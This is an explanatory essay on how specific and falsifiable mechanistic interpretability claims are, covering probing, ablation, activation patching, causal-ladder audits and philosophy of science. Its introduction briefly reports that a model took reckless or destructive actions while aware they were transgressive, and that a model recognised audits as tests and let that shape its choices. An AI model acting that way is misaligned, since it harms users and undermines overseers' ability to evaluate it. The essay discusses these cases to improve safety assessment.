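# How specific and falsifiable claims about neural network mechanisms should be

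## What a claim about a network's mechanism says

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and an automatic training process determines its numerical settings, called weights. Developers design that process but almost never understand the procedure that the finished network follows (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Researchers therefore divide the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. They publish mechanistic claims, which are statements about which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour, and how. Examples include the claim that a certain part copies a name from earlier in the sentence, and the claim that a small network adds numbers by rotating angles.

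Claims about a network's mechanism vary in grain (how much detail they include) and scope (the models, inputs, training runs and conditions they cover). Both affect how easy it is to show that a claim is wrong. Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard. They define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. An author who aims for that standard by making predictions gives critics a way to test the claim.

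People now use mechanistic claims to help judge whether a model is safe. In its June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware, while acting, that the actions are transgressive. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that the need for such analyses is growing because newer models solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. But these claims are hard to use when readers can't tell what they rule out. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained about a figure for a later model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's pipeline for reading the model's internals had scored 43% of audit transcripts as cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let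 that affect a choice, but the wording left cheema unsure how common such awareness was. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know which results would have led the company to the opposite conclusion. If no possible result would have, the claim gives no grounds for releasing the model or for holding it back. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, think this problem already limits the use of the field's findings in medical AI and autonomous systems, because the people responsible cannot certify that the findings are valid.

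### From a sentence to a score for the next word

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind the GPT, Gemini and Claude models. A transformer language model takes a piece of text and gives a score to every possible next word. For example, given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary", as a competent reader would. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and interpretability researchers still use it because it is small enough to analyze in detail.

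The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Researchers call the vector at each position the residual stream. The network's components take this vector as input and add their output to it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

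Attention heads move information between positions. For position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and these weights sum to one. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the head then adds to the stream

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV},$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix fixed in training. At the last token, "to", a head might put most of its weight on "Mary" and so add a vector that makes "Mary" a likelier next word. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It consists of many neurons, and each neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation, a number that depends on the input, and adds the product to the stream.

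After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at "to" into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model's probability for a token is proportional to $e$ raised to its logit, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities. Because every component only adds to the stream, a logit is (apart from a final rescaling) a sum of contributions from individual heads and MLP layers. Researchers routinely use this sum to work out how much one head contributed directly to the logit for "Mary".

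In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues turned the sentence into a task called indirect object identification. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The average across 100,000 examples was 3.56. In a single sentence, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and gave it an average probability of 49%. Results can differ between versions of the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on its own version. The task suits testing because the answer is a single token and the researcher controls everything else in the sentence. It also has an obvious solution,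 which is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of the model's attention heads carry out this procedure.

GPT-2 small is also one of many networks that its training recipe could have produced. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, both set by a number called the seed. Training with another seed produces a network with different weights, which may do the task equally well but in a different way. A claim about the ninth head in the ninth layer therefore applies only to that one trained network, unless there is evidence that it holds for others.

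### Features and circuits

Engineers build networks from heads, layers and neurons, but these need not be the right parts for an explanation. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads do too. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) that stand for something. For example, if the vector at a name lies far along some direction exactly when that name has occurred before, the direction tracks repetition, and later components can use it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a well-known real feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active for the Golden Gate Bridge, in text in several languages and in images. When Anthropic forced this feature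 to ten times its usual maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

Researchers use the word "feature" in different senses. Ferrando and colleagues use it for a human-interpretable property of the input, others use it for the direction that represents the property, and Sharkey and colleagues concede that satisfying formal definitions are hard to find. Someone who writes that GPT-2 small has a repetition feature may mean only that repetition can be detected in the activations, or may mean that a specific direction represents repetition and causes the model's answer, and different experiments would refute each claim.

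Finding such directions is hard because a network seems to hold more features than its vectors have dimensions. It could do so by giving the features directions that are nearly at right angles, which would cause some interference between them. This idea, called superposition, is still a hypothesis. The usual tool for separating the features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The researcher records the activations of one layer over a large amount of text. An encoder turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, a penalty during training pushes nearly all of them to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the original vector by adding up the dictionary directions that remain active. The researcher then reads the passages on which a dictionary entry is most active and gives the entry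 a label, such as "repeated name".

The rebuilt vector never exactly matches the original. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million entries into GPT-4, after which the model predicted text about as well as one with a tenth of its training compute. The entries also depend heavily on the text used to train the autoencoder. So a claim about an autoencoder feature is partly a claim about the autoencoder. The field has not settled on a unit of description, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) goes back to plain neurons, which need no second network. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

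A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. If the network is drawn as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, the circuit is a piece of that graph. Researchers test a circuit by disabling everything outside it and comparing what remains with the full network. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the two match. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit purely operationally, as a sparse piece of the graph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and this piece varies with how one draws the graph, selects the edges and scores the match. A good faithfulness score alone does not establish that the circuit is how the network does the task, though readers tend to interpret the claim that way.

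### Probing, ablating and patching the sentence

Suppose a researcher suspects that, by the middle of GPT-2 small, the activations already encode which of the two names occurs twice. The easiest check is a probe, a small classifier trained to read information out of a network's activations. The researcher writes a few thousand sentences on the same pattern, half repeating the first name and half the second, runs the model on them, and saves the vector $x$ at "to" after, say, layer 6. A simple probe learns a direction $u$ and a threshold $b$, and outputs "first name" whenever $u \cdot x > b$. If it does well on sentences with new names, $x$ contains the information in a form that a later component could use.

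The information a probe finds may be a by-product that no later component uses to produce the answer. Lan and colleagues list confusing correlation with causation as the pitfall of probing, and advise researchers to follow a probe with an intervention.

Ablation is an intervention in which the researcher replaces the output of one component, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures the change in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The result depends a lot on the replacement. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Later components may rely on the head's usual output as a constant, so a fall in the score can reflect general damage. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a set of reference sentences. Their reference sentences had the same grammar and three unrelated names,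 such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The average keeps whatever is constant across those sentences, such as the fact that the head is outputting some name, but removes the information about which name. Resampling ablation substitutes the head's output on a single other sentence, so later components receive a value that the head does produce, but the wrong one for this sentence.

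The three can disagree, and Makou and colleagues warn that the choice among them may change which circuit a researcher finds. Ablation can also miss a component that matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads that normally play no part in the task but take over when another head fails. In one study, this compensation made up for about 70% of the loss. A small drop after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the component was not contributing.

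Activation patching copies a component's activation from one input's run into another's and measures the effect on the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break it into three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence and the researcher stores the activations. In the corrupted run, it processes a sentence with a different right answer. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which calls for "John". In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted sentence again, except that one component $k$ gets its stored value from the clean run. The score is the metric after patching minus the metric on the corrupted run, which Lan and colleagues write as

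$$\Delta_F(k) = F\big(M^{(k)}_{\text{patched}}(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}})\big).$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the corrupted sentence, and $F$ is the metric, in this case the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Zhang and Nanda also divide the score by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means the patch restored nothing and 1 means it restored everything. All the numbers in this example are invented:

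| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | $F$ | $\Delta_F$ | Share of gap restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 | | |
| Corrupted | 12.0 | 14.0 | −2.0 | | |
| Corrupted, head A patched | 13.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| Corrupted, head B patched | 12.1 | 14.0 | −1.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Corrupted, head C patched | 12.0 | 11.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 |

The gap is 3.0 − (−2.0) = 5.0. Patching head A moves $F$ from −2.0 to 0.5, a score of 2.5, which is half the gap. Head B's score is close to zero. Head C has the same score as head A, but only because the logit for "John" falls; the logit for "Mary" does not rise. The corrupted run gives the wrong name a high logit, and a patch that merely damages the model tends to lower it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the separate logits, even though they trust the logit difference more than other metrics.

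Researchers can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one, which is resampling ablation with a carefully chosen second sentence. The two directions can give different results. If two heads both deliver "Mary" and either is enough, corrupting one in the clean run changes nothing, so researchers miss both heads, while restoring either one in the corrupted run brings the answer back. If the answer needs both heads, corrupting one alone breaks the answer, but restoring one alone doesn't bring it back. Someone who writes "head A is responsible for the answer" could mean either experiment and should state which.

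The choice of corrupted sentence matters as much. If "Mary" replaces the second "John", both sentences still contain a repeated name, so a head that only detects that some name has occurred twice will behave the same in both runs and score about zero, however important it is. If "Alice" replaces the second "John" instead, no name repeats, and the head's effect can appear in the score. Zhang and Nanda also tried adding random noise to the second name instead of swapping it, as others do. On this task and model, the two methods identified different sets of heads.

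A score of 2.5 for head A supports only the claim that, for this pair of sentences and this metric, the head's output carries part of what separates "John gave" from "Mary gave". The claim that head A copies the name that occurs only once goes well beyond the score. If that claim is true, the head should do the same for Alice and Bob, and with the names in either order, and it should attend to the name it copies. Another run of the model could contradict any of these predictions.

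## How much detail published claims commit themselves to

The patching score for head A and the claim that head A copies a name differ in their level of detail. We can distinguish five levels, all of which can apply to the sentence about Mary and John.

| Level | Example claim | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | After layer 6, the vector at "to" contains the information about which name occurs twice | Probes of the stated kind do no better than guessing on new names |
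| Involvement | Head A affects the choice between the names | Patching head A, in either direction, never changes the logit difference |
| Role | Head A copies the name it attends to | Head A attends to "Mary" but raises the logit of some other word |
| Algorithm | Some heads find the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name | The copying heads still avoid the repeated name when the steering heads are off |
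| Completeness | These 26 heads are the whole mechanism, and the model has no other | The model still does the task with all 26 disabled |

Claims about presence have a long history. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a boom between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used probes to look for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length in networks' activations. What such a claim rules out depends on the probe. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a study of networks that recognize what a drone is trying to do, separates three properties that people often run together. A representation $\phi(O)$ of an observation $O$ encodes a property $M$ if

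$$I(\phi(O); M) > \delta,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the property, and $\delta$ is a threshold above zero. Whether $M$ is decodable depends also on a stated family of probes and a tolerated error, since a nonlinear probe may succeed where a linear one fails. A classifier $f$ uses $M$ if, for some pair of values,

$$P(f(O) \mid do(M=m_1)) \neq P(f(O) \mid do(M=m_2)).$$

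The "do" marks a value the researcher imposes. A property can be decodable from a representation even if changing it doesn't affect the classifier's output.

If a probe can read the repeated name from the vector at "to" after layer 6, some earlier head must have moved information about the names there, but later components may not use that information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a parallel in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorize it.

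A claim of involvement identifies a part that matters without specifying what it does. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against inferring a head's role from what a probe can read there, even when the head is important for the behaviour and researchers can reverse the effect of ablating it. The paper calls for an intervention matched to the proposed role. For head A, a researcher could make it attend to "Alice" and check that the logit for "Alice" rises.

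*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) divides an algorithmic explanation into what the algorithm is and where in the network it runs. Some researchers find the components first and then interpret them, while others start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats finding a circuit and explaining it as separate phases. A researcher can find a circuit and publish a diagram of it while knowing little about the algorithm it runs. Wang and colleagues went further for the Mary-and-John task and proposed what each group of attention heads does.

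Completeness bundles several claims. The circuit might leave nothing out, contain nothing superfluous, or be the only one that does the task. Lan and colleagues write the condition for nothing being superfluous as

$$\forall k \in C: \; F_D(M, C \setminus \{k\}) > F_D(M, C).$$

Here $F_D$ measures the mismatch between the full model $M$ and the circuit $C$ on a dataset $D$, so removing any component $k$ has to increase it. More than one circuit may pass this test, in which case the evidence supports only an equivalence class, a set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish.

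The levels run from less detail to more, but researchers don't have to find evidence for them in that order. For example, an ablation can show that a head matters even when no probe finds anything recognizable in its output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) has a similar scale for features and warns that its levels don't form a chain of logical implications. A researcher may decode a feature's value without finding the direction that represents it, or find the direction without learning how the network uses it.

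### Scope, causal strength and numerical precision

A detailed claim can have a very small scope. *Verdicts*, an unsigned guide to grading mechanistic claims, gives its top grade to an explanation of every weight matrix in a one-layer toy network that only does modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division). Claims about induction heads are less detailed but apply more widely. These heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, and researchers have found them in many models. A claim with even less detail can hold for almost any network. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link from each neuron to all those downstream, which merely reproduces the architecture the engineers chose.

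Claims often apply more narrowly as they become more detailed. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that sparse autoencoders trained on different models find some of the same concepts and patterns of organization, although the more detailed concepts vary with the training text. In one case, researchers trained autoencoders on the same model with different text, and a "refusal" feature from chat-formatted data did not generalize to web text. The label was equally detailed in both settings, but the feature applied more narrowly than the word "refusal" suggests.

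The strength of the causal evidence for a claim is also separate from the claim's level of detail. Disabling every attention head in GPT-2 small would stop any information about the names from reaching "to", and the model would fail the task, but this would tell us almost nothing about how the model picks "Mary". Conversely, an autoencoder feature can have a very specific label that no one has tested with an intervention. *Verdicts* therefore grades the strength of the evidence separately from the level of description.

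Precise numbers can also make a claim seem more detailed than it is. Wang and colleagues report an average logit difference of 3.56, which measures the model's output and doesn't describe any of its internal parts. The claim that some heads copy the name that occurs only once contains no numbers, but it describes the mechanism in much more detail. Numbers add detail when they describe the computation itself, for example in a formula that predicts a head's output from its input.

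### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The largest count of how researchers word their claims uses a different ladder, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal questions in general. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper about bringing causal inference into interpretability, explains the ladder's three rungs with the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. Let $h$ be the model's internal representation and $y$ its response.

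- **Association:** do the activations differ between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers? If $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, refusal is decodable from them.
- **Intervention:** does replacing the activations with chosen values $\tilde h$ change how often the model refuses? The researcher compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with $p(y)$. A difference means that this edit changes refusal under the tested conditions.
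- **Counterfactual:** on one particular prompt that got past the model's safeguards, would a different activation have made the model refuse?

Evidence on one rung of Pearl's causal ladder does not justify claims on a higher one. Answering a counterfactual question takes three steps in his scheme. The researcher infers what produced the observed run, changes one variable, and works out what would have followed with everything else held fixed. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have output if its fifth-layer activation had been the one for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that standard activation patching makes the change but lacks the causal model needed for the other two steps. They think most counterfactual claims in interpretability are actually claims about interventions.

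Other researchers would dispute this. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats a network's computation as its causal model, in which the input fully determines every activation. *The Tangled Web They Weave* describes ablations that carry out all three of Pearl's steps by changing the input and running the unchanged network. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) notes that a "causal method" in interpretability usually just means one that employs "counterfactual interventions", which is what many researchers already call patching and ablation.

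For a single prompt and a single activation, the critics seem right. The researcher has the input and the weights, so there is nothing hidden to infer, and rerunning the model with the new activation gives the counterfactual output. Joshi and colleagues have a stronger case when the question is about a human concept. "Would the model have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful?" has no definite answer until someone specifies which activations count as recognizing harm and what else would change along with them. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers as an open research problem.

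### Wording and method in 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers, dated 2021 to 2026, that cover the main methods in the field. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the annotation with human oversight. It placed the method behind each claim on one of Pearl's rungs, and placed the wording separately. Probing counted as association, while patching, ablation and steering (adding a vector to the activations to change behaviour) counted as intervention. Only methods such as tests of necessity or proofs of uniqueness counted as counterfactual. For the wording, the annotator followed a codebook with lists of typical phrases:

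| Rung | Typical wording |
|---|---|
| Association | "predicts", "is decodable from", "activates on" |
| Intervention | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores", "the circuit" |

The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of the claims that they could score, with a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 63%. In 12.4% it was two rungs higher, meaning the researchers had only observed the model but described the result in words from the bottom row of the table. That figure is small because few claims in the sample rested on observation alone. By the paper's breakdown, there were 36 of them, and 23 (nearly two thirds) had a two-rung gap. The other 150 claims rested on interventions. No claim rested on a counterfactual method, so any phrase from the bottom row produced a gap.

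The gap was about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as in the rest of the papers (52.9%), so a lack of space doesn't explain it. It varied with the type of paper. On average, 64% of the claims in a paper on circuit discovery had a gap, compared with 35% in a paper on applied uses, though the sample had only 16 papers on circuit discovery and seven on applied uses.

Two kinds of overstatement are typical. In one, a researcher trains a probe on layer 12, finds that it classifies a text's sentiment with 92% accuracy, and writes that the layer encodes sentiment. The accuracy shows only that the information can be decoded, while "encodes" suggests that the model relies on it. In the other, a researcher finds a circuit by patching and calls it "the circuit". Patching can show that changing these components changes the behaviour, but "the" suggests that no other set of components would produce it.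 Joshi and colleagues trace the habit to neuroscience and engineering, where people use such phrases as names.

Applied papers mostly avoid both slips because they report whether a tool works. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on monitoring a deployed model with probes, which reports that "probes fail to generalise", as an example of well-matched language. A sentence like that makes no claim about a mechanism, so it leaves little room to overstate one. The lower rate of slips in applied papers therefore isn't evidence that applied researchers are more careful when they do explain mechanisms.

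### How much the rate depends on the coding

The audit's weakest point is its judgment about wording. Joshi and colleagues had seven language models, again including Opus 4.5, classify the same claims with the same codebook. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and set a target of above 0.6 before seeing the data. Agreement was 0.66 on methods but only 0.56 on wording, and all seven models put the wording on the same rung for just 34.4% of the claims.

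The estimated share of claims with a gap depended heavily on the annotator, ranging from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9% of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% in interactive sessions with human oversight. The published interval doesn't cover this variation, because it was computed by resampling the 50 papers with one fixed set of annotations. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among the models could also be misleading, since they were all trained on text that includes interpretability papers and may share the same biases.

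Joshi and colleagues also tried a more lenient coding. Twelve of the 99 gaps rested solely on a definite article or a conventional verb, and ignoring those lowers the rate to 47%. Other coding choices raise the rate. They put "may encode" on the same rung as "encodes", and they gave no credit to authors who wrote "the circuit" in the abstract but acknowledged later that other circuits might exist. They chose these rules to measure what a policymaker or a hurried reader might take from the text.

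A bigger problem is that their paper classifies "encodes" in two ways. The codebook puts the word on the counterfactual rung, but their proposed checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" under association. An author could follow the checklist, write that layer 12 encodes sentiment based on a probe, and still receive a two-rung gap between claim and evidence in the audit. Interchange interventions, which swap part of a representation between two inputs, are also classified inconsistently, under intervention in the codebook and under counterfactual in the checklist.

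Researchers elsewhere are no more consistent. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* defines encoding as mutual information alone, which is a weaker requirement than a successful probe. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of how several disciplines talk about representation, describes one common conception on which researchers train a decoder, often a linear one, and test whether the information is available to it. Some of the two-rung gaps may therefore reflect a disagreement about what a word means, though we can't tell from the audit how many.

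The bottom row of wording also mixes counterfactual questions with grain. A claim that a head performs a certain job, or that a circuit is the only one, is not about what would have happened on a particular prompt. If the annotators had accepted the argument that patching answers counterfactual questions, most of the one-rung gaps would have disappeared, since they typically pair an intervention such as patching with wording from the bottom row. But there would still be no more evidence that the circuit is unique or that the head does the job. In terms of grain, these papers present evidence of involvement and describe it as a role, an algorithm or a complete mechanism. That is a problem whichever side is right about Pearl's rungs.

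Joshi and colleagues warn readers not to cite the rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. They measured how far a reader could over-interpret the wording, not whether the findings were correct or what the authors meant. One paper they used to calibrate the annotators described its result as "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm. The wording went beyond the method, but several groups have independently replicated the result. Given the spread between annotators, the audit supports only a loose estimate that between a third and two thirds of the sampled claims use words that a reader could take to mean more than the method established.

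### Unstated assumptions behind causal claims

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes a disclosure rule for causal claims, checked whether authors state the conditions under which their experiments support their causal claims. They call these conditions identification assumptions, and the wording of a claim alone doesn't reveal them. For example, suppose that patching head A restores "Mary". Before concluding that the model normally gets the answer through head A, a researcher has to assume that the patch did not activate a parallel circuit that is otherwise dormant.

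They began with ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction, a method that matches parts of a network to the variables of a simpler causal model. None had a section on its identification assumptions. Six discussed them partially, and four didn't state them explicitly. Eight of the abstracts implied a causal claim without making one outright, and the other two made one without giving the basis for it. Five papers used a validation score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions under which the score would support it. Three more did so with caveats. The remaining two, both critiques of existing methods, treated validation scores and these assumptions separately.

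Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, and one person coded them, so the counts are not estimates for the field as a whole. Some details also need checking. For example, they say Wang and colleagues patched ten attention heads, though the circuit has 26.

A second audit covered 30 papers with two human coders, who saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. They found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30, which Lin and Liu present as their most robust result. But the coders couldn't tell from an abstract whether the full paper had such a section, so the result shows only that no abstract mentioned one. The evidence about full texts comes from the first ten papers. The coders' agreement on whether an abstract partially disclosed its assumptions was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When another coder went through the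 30 records, agreement with the earlier labels on disclosure was 0.08.

Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers offered a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. Under the stricter rule, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did this, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu suggest that researchers who use patching have become more careful because others have published demonstrations of how it can mislead.

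## What makes a mechanistic claim falsifiable, and when precision helps

The claim that layer 12 "encodes" sentiment is hard to refute, because people disagree about which result would count against it. The philosopher Karl Popper called a theory falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and held that only falsifiable theories are scientific. Lee and colleagues apply the idea to interpretability, calling a claim falsifiable if targeted tests or interventions could in principle prove it wrong.

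According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the view grew out of a contrast that struck Popper as a young man in Vienna. Einstein's theory of relativity implied that massive bodies deflect light. Most physicists of the time would have thought this very unlikely, and the theory would have failed if astronomers had found otherwise. But followers of Freud and Adler could explain any human behaviour, so no behaviour counted against their theories. They saw this as a strength, but Popper thought it meant the theories predicted nothing.

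Popper treated a scientific law as a prohibition. "All As are X" means the same as "no A is not X", so a single A that isn't X contradicts it. Similarly, the claim that a given attention head copies whatever name it attends to rules out any sentence in which the head attends to a name and raises the logit of some other word. If a researcher adds that the logit rises in proportion to the attention weight, a rise of the wrong size also contradicts the claim. A claim that rules out more is more informative, but it is less likely to be true before anyone tests it, since there are more ways for it to be wrong. Popper concluded that scientists should want informative claims, even though they are improbable, and should test them hard.

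To refute a claim that something exists, a researcher has to rule out every candidate. In most sciences nobody can search everywhere, but GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, so a researcher can test the claim "GPT-2 small has a head that copies names" by checking them all. The claim "some direction in the activations represents repetition" can't be tested this way, because there are infinitely many directions. To make it refutable, its author has to name the direction or the procedure that finds it.

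### How likely a false claim is to fail

A falsifiable claim may still face only easy tests. To address this, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, use the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a claim would very probably have failed if it were false. They want researchers to ask how likely their method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent when it is absent.

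Lee and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical translation model with a neuron that is active in sentences about doctors, and a dataset in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Every sentence in the dataset is consistent with both the claim that the neuron detects doctors and the claim that it detects men. A thousand more sentences of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two claims, but a few sentences about female doctors could refute one of them.

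In the invented patching results for GPT-2 small, measuring the share of the gap restored was an equally weak test. The claim that head C copies "Mary" would have passed it but failed the more severe test of checking whether the logit for "Mary" rose.

Vilas and colleagues suggest several ways to make tests more severe. The predictions should at least differ from those expected of an untrained network. Researchers should ask whether another plausible mechanism would produce the same results, and compare the candidates. They can also try the method on a system whose design they know, to see whether the method rejects a false account of it.

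### When the ablation takes the blame

Suppose a researcher claims that GPT-2 small relies on head A to predict "Mary", ablates the head, and finds that the score hardly changes. This seems to refute the claim, but the researcher can answer, perhaps correctly, that a backup head took over or that the replacement value still carried information about the name.

The difficulty is an old one. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a theory usually implies an observation only in combination with auxiliary assumptions, for example about the instruments. If $T$ is the theory, $A$ the assumptions and $O$ the predicted observation, then

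$$(T \wedge A) \rightarrow O, \qquad \neg O, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg(T \wedge A).$$

When a prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions used to derive it must be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that the scientist can logically choose to modify either the theory or the assumptions. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after Duhem and the logician W. V. Quine.

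Researchers have disagreed about whether class-selective neurons are important to neural networks. A neuron is class-selective if its response varies a lot between categories, such as one that is active for cats and little else. Leavitt and Morcos review the experiments in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). In 2018, Morcos and others ablated single neurons and found that the highly selective ones were no more important than the rest. Another group confirmed this for single neurons, but selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when they ablated many neurons together. Leavitt and Morcos attribute the difference to redundancy, since other neurons can compensate for a missing one. A third group, working on language tasks, found that ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. Defenders of selective neurons could therefore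 blame the unfavourable results on the ablation method.

Leavitt and Morcos also saw that no form of ablation can show whether networks need to learn class-selective neurons at all, because ablation removes neurons from a network that has already learned to work with them. In a separate study, they therefore added a penalty for class selectivity during training. They found that selectivity was largely unnecessary and that reducing it sometimes improved performance. This is good evidence about what networks need, but weaker evidence about whether an ordinary network, trained without the penalty, uses the selective neurons it has.

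To prevent convenient excuses, Popper argued that scientists must agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory. For an ablation, that means naming the components, the replacement values, the test sentences and the size of the drop before running the experiment. The test still depends on auxiliary assumptions, but the researcher has accepted them before knowing whether the result will be welcome. Even so, Popper acknowledged that in practice one conflicting observation is never enough to refute a theory, because the observation may itself be wrong.

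### Revisions that predict something new

Researchers who abandoned every claim at its first failure would lose some good ones. The philosopher Imre Lakatos pointed out that astronomers kept Newton's theory for decades although Mercury's orbit didn't fit it. He thought they were right, even though Einstein's theory eventually replaced Newton's.

Lakatos called a series of revisions to a theory progressive if each one predicts something that neither the earlier versions nor the rival theories did, and some of these predictions come true. He called the series degenerating if the revisions only explain failures after the event, or if their new predictions keep failing. For example, when a planet strayed from its expected path, a Newtonian could propose that an unseen body was pulling on it, and astronomers could then look for that body.

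A researcher who blames backup heads for a failed ablation could be making either kind of revision. If the researcher only mentions the possibility, the claim about head A becomes compatible with both a drop in the score and no drop, so it rules out less than before. If the researcher names the backup heads, the revised claim makes two new predictions that could easily be wrong: their outputs will change when head A is off, and ablating all of them together will destroy the preference for "Mary".

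*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) borrows a test for ad hoc hypotheses from the philosopher Samuel Schindler. A hypothesis added to explain an awkward result is ad hoc if neither the original explanation nor background knowledge supports it. By this test, appealing to backup heads is arguably not ad hoc today, because researchers have found such heads in some cases. But the same appeal could excuse almost any failed ablation, so it shouldn't save a claim unless someone finds backup heads in the case at hand.

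Defenders of a claim can also save it by narrowing it. Lakatos studied this in mathematics, using the rule that a solid's vertices minus its edges plus its faces equals two. A solid shaped like a picture frame breaks the rule, so defenders can restrict it to solids without holes, but this also excludes some solids with holes that obey the rule. If they keep excluding whatever doesn't fit, they end up saying that the rule holds for all solids for which it holds. Saying that head A copies names "whenever it is acting as a copying head" is circular in the same way. Restricting the claim to sentences with exactly two names avoids this circularity, because anyone can pick out those sentences without first looking at what the head does.

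### Rewriting a hypothesis about selective neurons

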